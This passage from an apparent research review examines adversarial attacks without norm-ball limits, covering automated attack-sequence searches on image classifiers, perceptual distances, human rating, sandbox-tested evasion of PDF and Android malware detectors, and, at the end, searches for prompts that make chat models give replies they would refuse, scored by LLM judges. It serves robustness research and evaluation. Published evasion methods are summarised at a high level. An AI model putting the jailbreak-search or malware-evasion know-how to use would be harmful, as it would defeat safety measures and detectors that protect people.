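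| TRADESv2 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% | not tested |

Mao and colleagues took every base attack in their pool from the warm-up, so that the defences would not face unfamiliar ones. The pool includes 17 image corruptions at the lowest severity, such as fog, blur and reduced contrast. Its spatial attack tries 125 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 5 pixels, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Its black-box attack, SPSA, takes 100 steps and may change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The pool leaves out the Boundary attack, the warm-up attack that did the most damage to TRADESv2.

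The search used 1,000 training images, and the final test used all 250 test images. The program chose only which attacks to run and in what order. Each attack kept its warm-up strength, and the objective did not penalize computation.

Mao and colleagues show five of the strong sequences that the search found:

1. Contrast, shot noise, SPSA
2. Contrast, fog, SPSA
3. Fog, zoom blur, SPSA
4. Fog, fog, SPSA
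5. Rotation and shift, fog, SPSA

All five sequences end with SPSA. This order makes sense because the corruptions don't depend on the model, whereas SPSA uses the model's responses to build a precise pattern of small changes, which a later blur would probably damage. Under these sequences, the two defences were about as weak as the ordinary network in the table is under SPSA alone. The defences seem to have lost most of their protection against SPSA once the image was slightly foggy or had less contrast.

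SPSA's limit of 16/255 applies to the image it receives, not to the original, and the experiment had no limit on the total change. Fog lightens the whole picture, so many pixel values have probably changed by much more than 16/255 before SPSA starts.

The single-attack figures and the CAA figures may also follow different scoring rules. The leaderboard measures accuracy at 80% coverage, which lets a model abstain on its least confident predictions. Mao and colleagues reprint those figures without mentioning coverage, and do not say whether their own test allowed abstention. If it did not, part of the drop comes from counting low-confidence mistakes that the contest would have excluded. The 7.9% figure also cannot be a share of 250 images, since each image accounts for 0.4 percentage points. Perhaps the count left out some images, for example because the model abstained on them.

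### Overfitting or extra freedom

Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences were severely overfitted to the single attacks in the warm-up. Brown and colleagues had expected this, and built a trivial defence to show how easily it could happen. It adds random noise to the input and rounds the model's output to exactly 0 or 1, without making the underlying model more robust. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary, which stops the Boundary attack, and the rounding removes the small differences that SPSA needs to estimate a gradient.

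The other explanation is that a sequence of three attacks may change the image more than the designers had prepared for. The leaderboard calls the LLR entry LLR_ADV_TRAIN and lists Chongli Qin as a submitter. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) deals with norm-bounded changes. A model trained to resist changes within 16/255 of a clean image may do so well and still fail within 16/255 of a foggy one. In that case, the sequence has tested the model on a larger set of images without uncovering a flaw in how the model handles the original attacks.

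Both explanations could be partly right. Some further experiments would help to separate them:

- **A different attack inside the original limits.** Someone could run white-box PGD on the clean images with a budget of 16/255. If it broke the defences, they had fitted SPSA in particular. If they held, their robustness to small pixel changes was real, and the extra freedom would be the more likely cause.
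- **Weaker sequences.** If sequences with much lighter fog and a smaller SPSA budget still reduced accuracy to almost zero, the amount of change could hardly be the reason.
- **Accuracy after every stage.** If two rounds of fog already broke most images, SPSA would matter less than its place in all five sequences suggests.
- **Sequences that no search selected.** Only 400 of the 8,000 possible sequences of length three end with SPSA, so a researcher could run them all. If most worked about as well as the best one, the result would come from combining attacks and not from the search.

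LLR is the easier model to use for this work because Google lists its code as open and TRADESv2's as closed. The experiment with weaker sequences lacks a common measure for fog, rotation and pixel noise, so it cannot show that a sequence changes a picture no more than a single attack does.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an attack that schedules changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness together with norm-bounded noise. Confusingly, it is also called CAA. The paper reports that models trained on such combinations resist them better than models from other kinds of adversarial training. This result fits both explanations, because training on sequences would correct overfitting to single attacks and would also prepare a model for larger changes.

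The full contest allows attackers to use any unambiguous picture, so the defences would have to withstand this extra freedom too. If people could still recognise the birds and bicycles, the drop in accuracy would be a real failure, whichever explanation is right.

### No human ratings

Mao and colleagues acknowledge this condition in their appendix, which says that an unrestricted adversarial example must be unambiguous to a group of human judges. As evidence, they show sample images from the five sequences and state that these cause no semantic confusion. They report no human ratings of the images. The contest could not provide ratings either, because the warm-up had no judging and Google describes the main phase as still in preparation.

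The missing ratings make the size of the result more uncertain than its direction. TRADESv2 got 96% of the images wrong under CAA. If judges rejected a quarter of those images, valid errors would fall to 72%, and the upper bound on robust accuracy would rise from 4% to 28%. If judges rejected nine out of ten, CAA would still cause valid errors on 9.6% of images, about twice as many as the Boundary attack. So the sequences very likely beat the single attacks, assuming the same rules on abstention, but the conclusion that robust accuracy is "around zero" depends on nearly all the images being valid.

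The opening example in the same paper has a similar problem. In it, rotation followed by FGSM caused 26% more errors than an ensemble of the two. Applying both attacks in series could change each picture more than the ensemble could, and because the rotation could be zero, the series kept almost all of the ensemble's options.

A fairer baseline would rotate the image by a random angle and then apply FGSM. It could produce the same images as the series, but it would not choose the rotation to fool the model. If it did nearly as well as the series, the added freedom to rotate would explain most of the 26%. Validity is probably less of a concern here, because a bird is still clearly recognizable when the image is tilted.

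### What the ball had supplied

A norm ball does three jobs in an attack search, and the unrestricted experiment had to manage without any of them.

The norm ball gives the attack a projection, which PGD and CAA both depend on to bring a perturbed image back within the allowed limit. There is no comparable operation for a constraint such as "still clearly a bicycle". Clipping every pixel to within 16/255 of its original value would not work, because it would remove most of any added fog and undo most of a rotation.

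A norm ball makes attacks comparable. Two attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 choose from the same set of perturbed images, so the one that causes more misclassifications is stronger. Fog at severity 1 and a rotation of 30 degrees have no shared budget. If an attack sequence containing fog causes more misclassifications than one containing a rotation, it may be better at finding errors, or it may just change the images more. A longer sequence also has more chances to change an image, so its length acts as a kind of hidden budget. Mao and colleagues found that length mattered least under L2 and most in the unrestricted setting, where accuracy soon fell to around zero as sequences grew.

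**The norm ball lets a program check validity with very little computation.** Without it, people have to look at the images. If the unrestricted search had tried about 420 policies, as the L-infinity search did, with 1,000 images each, it would have produced about 420,000 final images. With three judges per image, people would have had to give about 1.26 million answers. Brown and colleagues planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team because people had to check them, and at that rate, checking the images from one search would take about 115 years.

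A search without a norm ball therefore needs an automatic check in place of human judges. The check may be a distance, a second model or a fixed limit on each attack. CAA used a fixed limit on each attack, an approach that assumes three changes that are harmless separately are also harmless together.

### How a search exploits a weak check

An imperfect check can do more harm in a search than its error rate suggests, because the search selects for policies that the check wrongly accepts. In an invented example, policy A fools the model on 10% of images, all of them valid. Policy B fools the model on only 4% of images in a valid way, but it ruins another 60%, so that people can no longer tell what they show and the model gets them wrong too. The automatic check rejects four fifths of the ruined images, but the fifth it accepts adds 12 percentage points to B's score, which is enough to rank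 B above A.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images that fool the model | 10% | 4% |
| Ruined images | 0% | 60% |
| Ruined images that pass the check | 0% | 12% |
| Score in the search | 10% | 16% |
| True success rate | 10% | 4% |

The search picks B over A, the better attack, and reports a success rate four times the true one. The check was wrong about only 12% of B's images and none of A's.

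For A to win, the check must pass fewer than one ruined image in ten, because if it passes a share q of them, B scores 4 + 60q, which must be below 10. In general, the share passed must be below the difference in valid successes divided by the difference in ruined images. Competing attacks are often much closer than A and B. If their valid success rates differed by 0.1 percentage points and the worse one ruined an extra 5% of images, the check would have to pass fewer than one ruined image in fifty.

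Trying more policies makes the problem worse. Suppose a check passes 5% of ruined images on average, but half of those ruined by heavy fog. A policy that ruins 60% of images with fog then has its score inflated by 30 points. A long search needs to find only one such weakness, so the check's average error rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to its error rate on the winning policy's images.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial examples as another case, because attackers search for inputs on which a classifier's usual accuracy no longer holds. An automatic validity check is also a classifier, so a search that has to get past it attacks both the check and the model.

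Human judges could look at the winner's images after the search. That would correct B's score to 4% but would not recover A. To find A, they would have to judge several of the leading policies, preferably ones that alter images in different ways, and they might still miss it if enough bad policies had scored higher.

### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

The norm ball strictly limits the size of a perturbation, but that limit is only a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looks for cases where the proxy fails. In these invariance-based adversarial examples, the perturbation changes the answer people give but not the model's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In one, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3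 into a 5, but overly insensitive models still classify it as a 3.

They made these images without attacking any model. For each test digit, their program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the test digit. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit:

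| Permitted change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average in successful cases | 55% | not given |

All labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digit images, so careless labelling does not explain these figures. The L-infinity budget of 0.3 is common for handwritten digits.

Even a correct proof of robustness cannot protect a model from changes that alter an image's correct label, because it only guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. One defence was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had made with this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images it agreed with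 people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

Training for robustness seems to make this worse. On the 21 program-generated images with a budget of 0.3 for which people had changed their answer, an undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained at the same budget never did. The sample is tiny, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across a series of models trained with increasing budgets, and even budgets below 0.1 left models more vulnerable than an undefended one.

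Images like these also make attack measurements unreliable. If a 3 has been changed into a 5 and the model correctly labels it a 5, the usual test counts an error, because it compares the model's answer with the original label. The measured accuracy is then not a valid upper bound on how often the model agrees with people, and a search scored by this test would be rewarded for finding such images.

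It is less clear how much this matters at the budgets used for CIFAR-10, since 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. A random change of the same size means nothing to people. Both examples use two to three times the usual budget, so they do not settle the earlier claim that some attacks mislead people even within 8/255.

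L2 has the same difficulty. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm is imperceptible. Any L2 budget large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. This problem arises in any picture with a small main object, because covering the object changes few pixels.

A better distance would not completely remove the problem either. Suppose a distance put every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. A program could then classify every picture without error by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, which would make adversarial tests unnecessary.

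### The dispute over norm balls as attacker models

Gilmer and colleagues object to norm balls for a different reason. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because their viewers will put up with an altered picture. Someone with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

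Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars crash doesn't need to alter a stop sign slightly, as papers often describe. The attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them over. It is therefore not obvious that designers should accept worse recognition of ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to tiny changes.

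The ball also excludes some changes that are hard for a person to notice, such as shifting a picture by one pixel, which for most pictures is a large change in any of the norms. The standard test starts from a randomly drawn image, whereas many attackers can choose their starting image. If a model has 60% robust accuracy, an attacker who can choose any image needs only one from the other 40% of images.

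In their 2019 defence of norm balls, Carlini and colleagues accept most of this. They treat the ball as a measurable minimum, not as a description of an attacker. Some researchers have also contributed to both sides. Carlini helped write that defence, the proposal for the unrestricted contest and the paper on invariance-based examples, while Goodfellow co-wrote the FGSM paper and Gilmer's critique. Sheatsley and colleagues call norms increasingly controversial but still build their 576 attacks around them, because existing attacks have converged on them.

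The reply is a convincing defence of using the ball to compare attacks, because a 0.1-point difference between two searches is measured on a fixed set of images, whether or not a real attacker would stay within that set. It is less convincing as a guide to building models. Meeting a minimum requirement should not make a model worse, yet the digit experiments found that training for robustness made models more likely to ignore meaningful changes. The ball has to be small enough that the correct answer never changes inside it, and even then the training may have side effects.

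For some kinds of data, such as malware, robustness within a small norm ball is not a sensible minimum requirement. Gilmer and colleagues consider it implausible that malware authors would take a random malicious program and change only a few of the features that a detector measures. They can rewrite or encrypt most of the code as long as the program still works, and some already do. Changing a single byte can also stop a program from running, so a small distance from the original does not guarantee that the altered file is still malware.

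## Constraints that can replace the norm ball

Without a norm ball, an attack search needs another rule for which altered inputs count as valid. Researchers have used fixed ranges for specific changes such as rotation, distances computed by neural networks, human raters, and tests of whether a file still works. For language models, they limit the attacker's effort and judge the model's reply. A norm ball provides a projection, a common budget and a fast validity check, and each of these alternatives provides only part of that.

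### Fixed ranges for named transformations

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues let an attack change a picture in six ways and give each its own range. These are the ranges for CIFAR-10:

| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 10 degrees either way |
| Brightness | up to 0.2 added or subtracted, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
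| Contrast | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Individual pixel values | up to 8/255 in L-infinity |

Each of the first five changes has a single parameter for the whole image, such as the angle. The attack runs PGD on that parameter, using the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and clips the result to the allowed range. Clipping is a true projection here and needs almost no computation.

Using gradients also takes much less computation than trying every combination. A grid with ten values for each of the five settings has 100,000 points, while five restarts of ten steps per setting take 250 steps. Hsiung and colleagues found that the gradient version was also the stronger attack for one fixed order of changes.

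#### Scheduling the order

Six changes can be applied to an image in 720 different orders. Mao and colleagues searched for an order once and applied it to every image. Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to adjust the order while the attack runs.

An order is a discrete choice, so it has no slope. The attack therefore works with a table of weights Z, in which z_ij says how strongly change j belongs in position i. Every row and every column adds up to one. At each position, the attack applies all n changes separately and blends the results according to the weights:

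```
s_i = z_i1 · A_1(s_(i-1)) + ... + z_in · A_n(s_(i-1))
```

The starting image s_0 is the original. The loss on the final blend does have a slope for each weight, which gives the update

```
Z_new = Sinkhorn( exp( Z + slopes of the loss ) )
```

Sinkhorn normalisation rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one again. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, then turns the weights into an actual order.

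Suppose there are only two changes, rotation and pixel noise, and all four weights start at 0.5. If the slopes are 0.4 for "rotation first" and "noise second" and 0 for the other two weights, the exponentials are about 2.46 and 1.65. Rescaling gives 0.60 and 0.40, so rotation goes first. The blended picture is used only to choose the order. It is not a permitted adversarial example, because no single sequence of changes produces it.

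The attack updates the order up to five times. On a CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity training, robust accuracy under all six changes was 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with scheduled orders. The difference was statistically significant on every CIFAR-10 model in a test with ten runs.

When perturbations are combined, the position of the pixel noise in the sequence matters most. On an ImageNet model with L-infinity training, a contrast change followed by pixel noise fooled the model on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. This is consistent with the unrestricted sequences that Mao and colleagues found, which all ended with SPSA.

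Adjusting all the settings together worked worse than adjusting them one at a time, even though changes can interact. On the CIFAR-10 model above, the joint version succeeded on 72% of correctly classified images, compared with about 96% for the one-at-a-time version. Hsiung and colleagues think the joint problem is harder to optimise because it has more variables.

#### Robustness inside and outside the ball

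The next table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-50 models under scheduled attacks. "Combined training" means adversarial training on all six changes, starting from a model already trained with L-infinity attacks.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Five transformations | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
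| CIFAR-10, combined | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, combined | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Models with L-infinity training did worse than ordinary models when the attack changed only colour, light and angle. Their robustness inside the ball did not carry over to these changes, and the training may have made them more vulnerable. Combined training helped a great deal, but the test used the same six changes and ranges as the training, so it did not measure robustness to other kinds of change.

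The ranges have to ensure that a transformed image keeps its correct label, and the range for hue is very wide. Even unrestricted hue shifts seldom matter for CIFAR-10, where a green lorry is still a lorry. But ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons, and a modest shift makes one look much like the other. Hue shifts alone lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ImageNet model from 62.4% to 38.1%.

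Some of the results don't depend on hue. Changing brightness, contrast and pixel noise together reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with L-infinity training to 19.1%, compared with about 49% for a similar ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. Combined training raised accuracy under the same three changes to 32.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy under these changes was 16.2% with L-infinity training and 18.4% with combined training, a much smaller advantage than the one in the table.

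Two attacks that use the same ranges are comparable, because they choose from the same set of pictures. But the ranges have no common unit, and allowing 30 degrees of rotation and less contrast might change how models rank. Hsiung and colleagues compared the top ten RobustBench models under AutoAttack and under their own attack and found rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.38, which they take as evidence that norm-ball tests are incomplete. Ten models are too few to settle this, because a rank correlation from ten models has a standard error of about a third. The random and scheduled versions of their attack agreed even less with each other, with a correlation of 0.16.

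#### Attacks the model has not trained on

A fairer test of general robustness uses changes that the designers did not train against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides 19 attacks for this purpose, 18 of them new, and builds a benchmark from eight. Defenders may not train on any of the attacks. One attack draws snowflakes and adjusts their brightness. Others overlay rings like wood grain, bend the picture, or change the numbers inside a JPEG file.

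Each attack is a differentiable function A(x, δ) of the image x and some hidden settings δ. The norm limit applies to δ instead of the pixels, so PGD and its projection work as usual, although the finished image may be far from the original in pixel values. Optimising the settings reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy to 1.6%, compared with 55.2% for random settings.

The benchmark score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks:

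| ImageNet model | No attack | L-infinity PGD, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

L2 training generalised better than L-infinity training, and two large modern networks with no adversarial training did better than both. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen changes is correlated with robustness in a norm ball but distinct from it.

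DINOv2's lead needs to be tested with stronger attacks. Its accuracy fell from 15.3% under L-infinity PGD to 0.8% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and to 0.0% when a targeted version was added, whereas the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks also use ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% against them may be far too high as well. Automated search is a promising way to strengthen these attacks. Since δ lies in a norm ball, a program could choose the loss, optimiser and step size for the snow attack just as it does for pixel noise.

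The eight attacks take 740 gradient steps per image, fewer than AutoAttack's maximum of 1,900, but repeating them for every candidate in a search still takes a lot of computation. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, where they searched for network designs that resist several kinds of attack. They dropped tests whose results largely duplicated those of others and used a statistical model to predict some of the remaining scores. A search for attack policies could save computation in the same way.

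Each attack has its own unit of strength, so medium snow and medium wood grain are equal only because Kaufmann and colleagues labeled both medium. The benchmark can compare two models on the same attacks, but it can't show whether snow is a stronger attack than wood grain.

An attack can also search over large shapes while keeping the norm ball. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) evolves a set of transparent circles, triangles or rectangles drawn on the image. With 100 circles, the search covers 700 numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. Before testing a candidate, the program clips every pixel to within 0.05 of the original. Without clipping, the easiest way to fool the model might be to paint over the object.

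### Perceptual distance

Fixed ranges cover only the kinds of change that someone has specified. A distance that matched human vision could cover all changes with a single limit. The most widely used attempt at such a distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the distance as follows. At each layer and position in the picture, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length one, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

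```
d(x, x') = || φ(x) - φ(x') ||_2
```

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. If the first picture produces (3, 4) and the second (4, 3), scaling each to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is about 0.28. If the second picture produced (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because only the relative values of the channels matter.

#### Staying inside the perceptual ball

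This ball has a complicated shape, so PGD's two operations both become harder. For the step, the attack treats the loss and φ as linear near the current picture. Let g be the gradient of the loss and J the table of slopes of φ with respect to the pixels. The best direction is

```
(JᵀJ)^(-1) g
```

which the attack approximates because inverting so large a matrix takes too much computation. Suppose two pixels affect the loss equally, but the second affects φ only a tenth as much as the first. The step then moves the second pixel 100 times as far as the first. The attack puts most of its changes where the distance hardly registers them.

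The projection is approximate too. When the picture leaves the ball, the attack looks for a nearby point inside it with a technique based on Newton's method. Laidlaw and colleagues also give a second attack that needs no projection during the run. It maximises

```
loss - λ · max(0, distance - ε)
```

and adjusts the penalty λ until it finds an adversarial example within the limit. Whichever attack someone uses, a final check is simple: compute φ for both pictures and measure the distance.

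The network that measures the distance can be the model under attack or a separate one. Using the same separate network for every model keeps the ball the same, so the results are comparable. If each model measures its own distance, the balls differ, and a model's lower robust accuracy may only mean that its ball is larger.

#### The human study and the results

Laidlaw and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers how noticeable seven types of attack were at several strengths. LPIPS agreed well with their judgements for all seven, which supports using one LPIPS limit for quite different changes. However, the study measured whether people notice a change, which is a stricter test than whether the correct answer has changed. For example, a picture with a large sticker on it still shows the same object, but it lies outside a ball of imperceptible changes.

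Their second attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained models against a faster version of this attack and tested them on five others: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, a spatial attack that bends the picture, and recolouring. An image counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly under all five. This perceptual training gave 32.5% robust accuracy, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

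Later tests by other groups found a smaller advantage or none. On ImageNet-100, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% over their eight attacks for perceptual training. The best norm-trained model reached 25.0% in their detailed results and 22.6% in their main text. Under the five scheduled transformations of Hsiung and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 models with perceptual training reached 17.5% and 12.2%, compared with 21.3% for L-infinity training. The first comparison may hide some of the benefit because it averages over attacks instead of counting only images classified correctly under all of them. The second allows any change of hue, which is plainly perceptible, so models trained on imperceptible changes were not specifically prepared for it.

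#### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS computes distance from the deep features of a neural network. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), such distances inherit the network's sensitivity to adversarial examples.

Researchers test such distances by checking how often they match people's judgments of which of two altered pictures is closer to a reference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes small changes that reverse a distance's ranking of the two pictures. Altering a single pixel reversed the ranking for 82% of samples with one version of LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) reports a similar failure in DreamSim, a newer learned distance. A perturbation of size 0.5 halved DreamSim's accuracy on this task, and one of size 2.0 reduced it to zero.

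These failures can distort an attack search in two ways. If the distance is large for pictures that look identical, the search rejects valid adversarial examples and the model seems more robust than it is, though the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. That bound fails if the search accepts a visibly changed picture because its distance is small. The *LipSim* experiments show the first kind of error. The second would do more harm, and the step formula above could lead to it because the formula favours changes that barely increase the distance.

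*R-LPIPS* and *LipSim* propose more robust distances, and *LipSim* also proves a bound on how much a small pixel change can alter the distance. The bound does not show that the distance agrees with human judgment on large changes. Anyone running a search that relies on a learned distance should therefore measure the winning images again with a different network and show a sample of them to people.

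### Human raters

People are the best judges of what a picture shows, but researchers still have to decide how many judges must agree. The 2018 contest required all three judges to be certain. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of their labellers to agree on a new digit. Kaufmann and colleagues showed each picture to four raters and took the majority answer.

A stricter rule rejects more doubtful pictures, and more good ones as well. Suppose raters answer independently. Each recognises a clear picture 95% of the time and a doubtful one 60% of the time:

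| Rule | Clear pictures accepted | Doubtful pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters correct | 86% | 22% |
| At least three of four correct | 99% | 48% |

For measuring robustness, the stricter rule is safer, because wrongly rejected pictures leave the result an upper bound and wrongly accepted ones may not.

Raters also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, so a study needs some of these for comparison. In the study by Kaufmann and colleagues, people chose the correct class from a list or marked the picture as corrupted:

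| Pictures | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| JPEG attack | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Snow attack | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch attack | 80.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of the eight attacks, as reported | 91.2% | 4.5% |

People were still right on about 91% of the attacked pictures, while the best model in the table above was right on 27.7%, so ruined pictures can explain only a small part of that gap. They can explain more of it for the glitch attack, which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars. A milder setting for that attack would make its results easier to trust.

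A study that checks an attack policy should concentrate on pictures that fooled the model, because these count as errors and may be ruined more often than the rest. If raters accept 90% of them, the standard error is 3 points with 100 pictures and about 1.3 with 500. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 90,000 pictures. Human ratings can confirm that an attack breaks a model, but they cannot distinguish between the many searched attacks inside the norm ball that differ by only a tenth of a point.

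#### Rating the result or every candidate

Kaufmann and colleagues paid $0.05 per answer, and raters took about four seconds each. At those rates, checking 1,000 final pictures with four raters per picture would cost $200 and take less than five hours. An unrestricted search of the size discussed in the previous section would need about 1.26 million answers, costing $63,000 and taking 1,400 hours. Rating only the pictures that fool the model would save little when an attack succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

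Human raters are more affordable for smaller searches. The memetic algorithm of Sun and colleagues scored 840 policies on 36 pictures each before its local search, and three raters could judge all of those pictures for about $4,500. Delay would be a bigger obstacle than money, because an evolutionary search cannot choose parents for the next generation until the raters have finished the current one.

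If people judge only the leading policies at the end, as in the example of policies A and B, those policies need to differ. Quality-diversity algorithms are suited to finding such a mix. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evolutionary methods that keep strong candidates for each of many kinds of behaviour instead of only the best overall. In an image search, the kinds could be fog, rotation and colour. If raters rejected the fog policy, the rotation and colour policies would still be available.

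### Tests of function

An attack on a computer program or document often has to preserve what the file does, and a machine can test that by running it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used this idea in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, a study of PDFrate and Hidost, two classifiers that detect malicious PDF files.

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. One search for malicious PDFs that evade a classifier uses genetic programming to make random changes to this tree. All it needs from the classifier is a score for each variant. A sandbox, an isolated computer on which malicious files can do no damage, opens each variant and records its behaviour. The search discards variants that no longer behave like the original and, among the rest, favours those the classifier scores as more harmless.

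Xu and colleagues started from 500 malicious files. For each file and each of the two classifiers, the search found a variant that kept the recorded behaviour and that the classifier labelled harmless. They conclude that the classifiers rely on superficial features that are common in malicious files but not needed for the malicious behaviour.

If a change breaks the file, the search has no formula for projecting it back to the nearest working version, so it discards the variant. Sandbox testing therefore takes up much of the running time, since opening a file and observing its behavior takes far longer than getting a score from a classifier. But the test is automated, so the search can apply it to every candidate.

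A sandbox may miss behaviour that appears only on another version of the software or after a long delay, and it may reject a working variant that failed for an unrelated reason. A long search could also produce variants that preserve exactly the behaviour the sandbox records while losing other behaviour. An independent test in a different environment would catch some of these cases.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sets out four things to specify for attacks on real objects such as programs:

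- **Available transformations:** the changes the attacker can actually make.
- **Preserved semantics:** the behaviour that must stay the same, and how to test it.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine when someone inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives simple cleaning before the classifier sees the object.

The last two constraints have no counterpart in the norm ball. A file can still work and fool the classifier but fail as an attack because a routine cleaning step removes the alteration.

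Pierazzi and colleagues also explain why restricting changes to a small ball around a file's features doesn't solve the problem. A classifier may describe a program by thousands of features, but an attacker changes those features by changing the program. Adding code to change one feature usually changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A change that looks ideal in the feature list may therefore match no working program.

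One attack on Android malware, tested on a dataset of about 170,000 apps, makes only additions designed to preserve the app's existing behaviour, rather than making random changes and testing the result. It evaded both a well-known classifier and a version hardened against such attacks, and took a few minutes on average to produce each adversarial app. Limiting the permitted changes in advance avoids many failed candidates, but it also excludes attacks that need other changes.

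Two searches for adversarial files are comparable if they use the same starting files, permitted changes, behaviour test and number of queries. They don't have to change the files by the same amount, because the attacker only needs a file that still works and that nobody notices.

### Text and language models

A limit on the number of edits is a poor validity check even for an ordinary text classifier. Adding "not" to a film review changes only one word but may reverse the meaning and change the correct label, while a complete rewrite can leave the label the same.

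Attacks on chat models usually have no limit on the input, so the attacker may submit any string to get a reply that the model should refuse to give. Validity then depends on whether the output does what the attacker wanted. A model might agree to a forbidden request and then write nonsense, which a poorly designed test would count as a success.

Without a norm ball, researchers limit the number of queries or the amount of computation. Evolutionary attacks now search over prompts, retrieved documents and agents' action sequences, among other things, according to Dong and colleagues. Gradients are often unavailable for these, and evaluating a single candidate can take a lot of computation. Dong and colleagues mention surrogate models, which predict a candidate's score without running the full test, as one way to reduce it. A surrogate adds its own errors to those of the final judge.

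#### How judge errors change the result

People could read every reply, but searches produce far too many, so another language model often does the judging. Its mistakes change the reported success rate in a predictable way:

```
reported = true rate · (1 - miss rate) + (1 - true rate) · false-alarm rate
```

The miss rate is the share of real successes that the judge overlooks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With both at 10%, the results would be:

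| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 80% | 74% |

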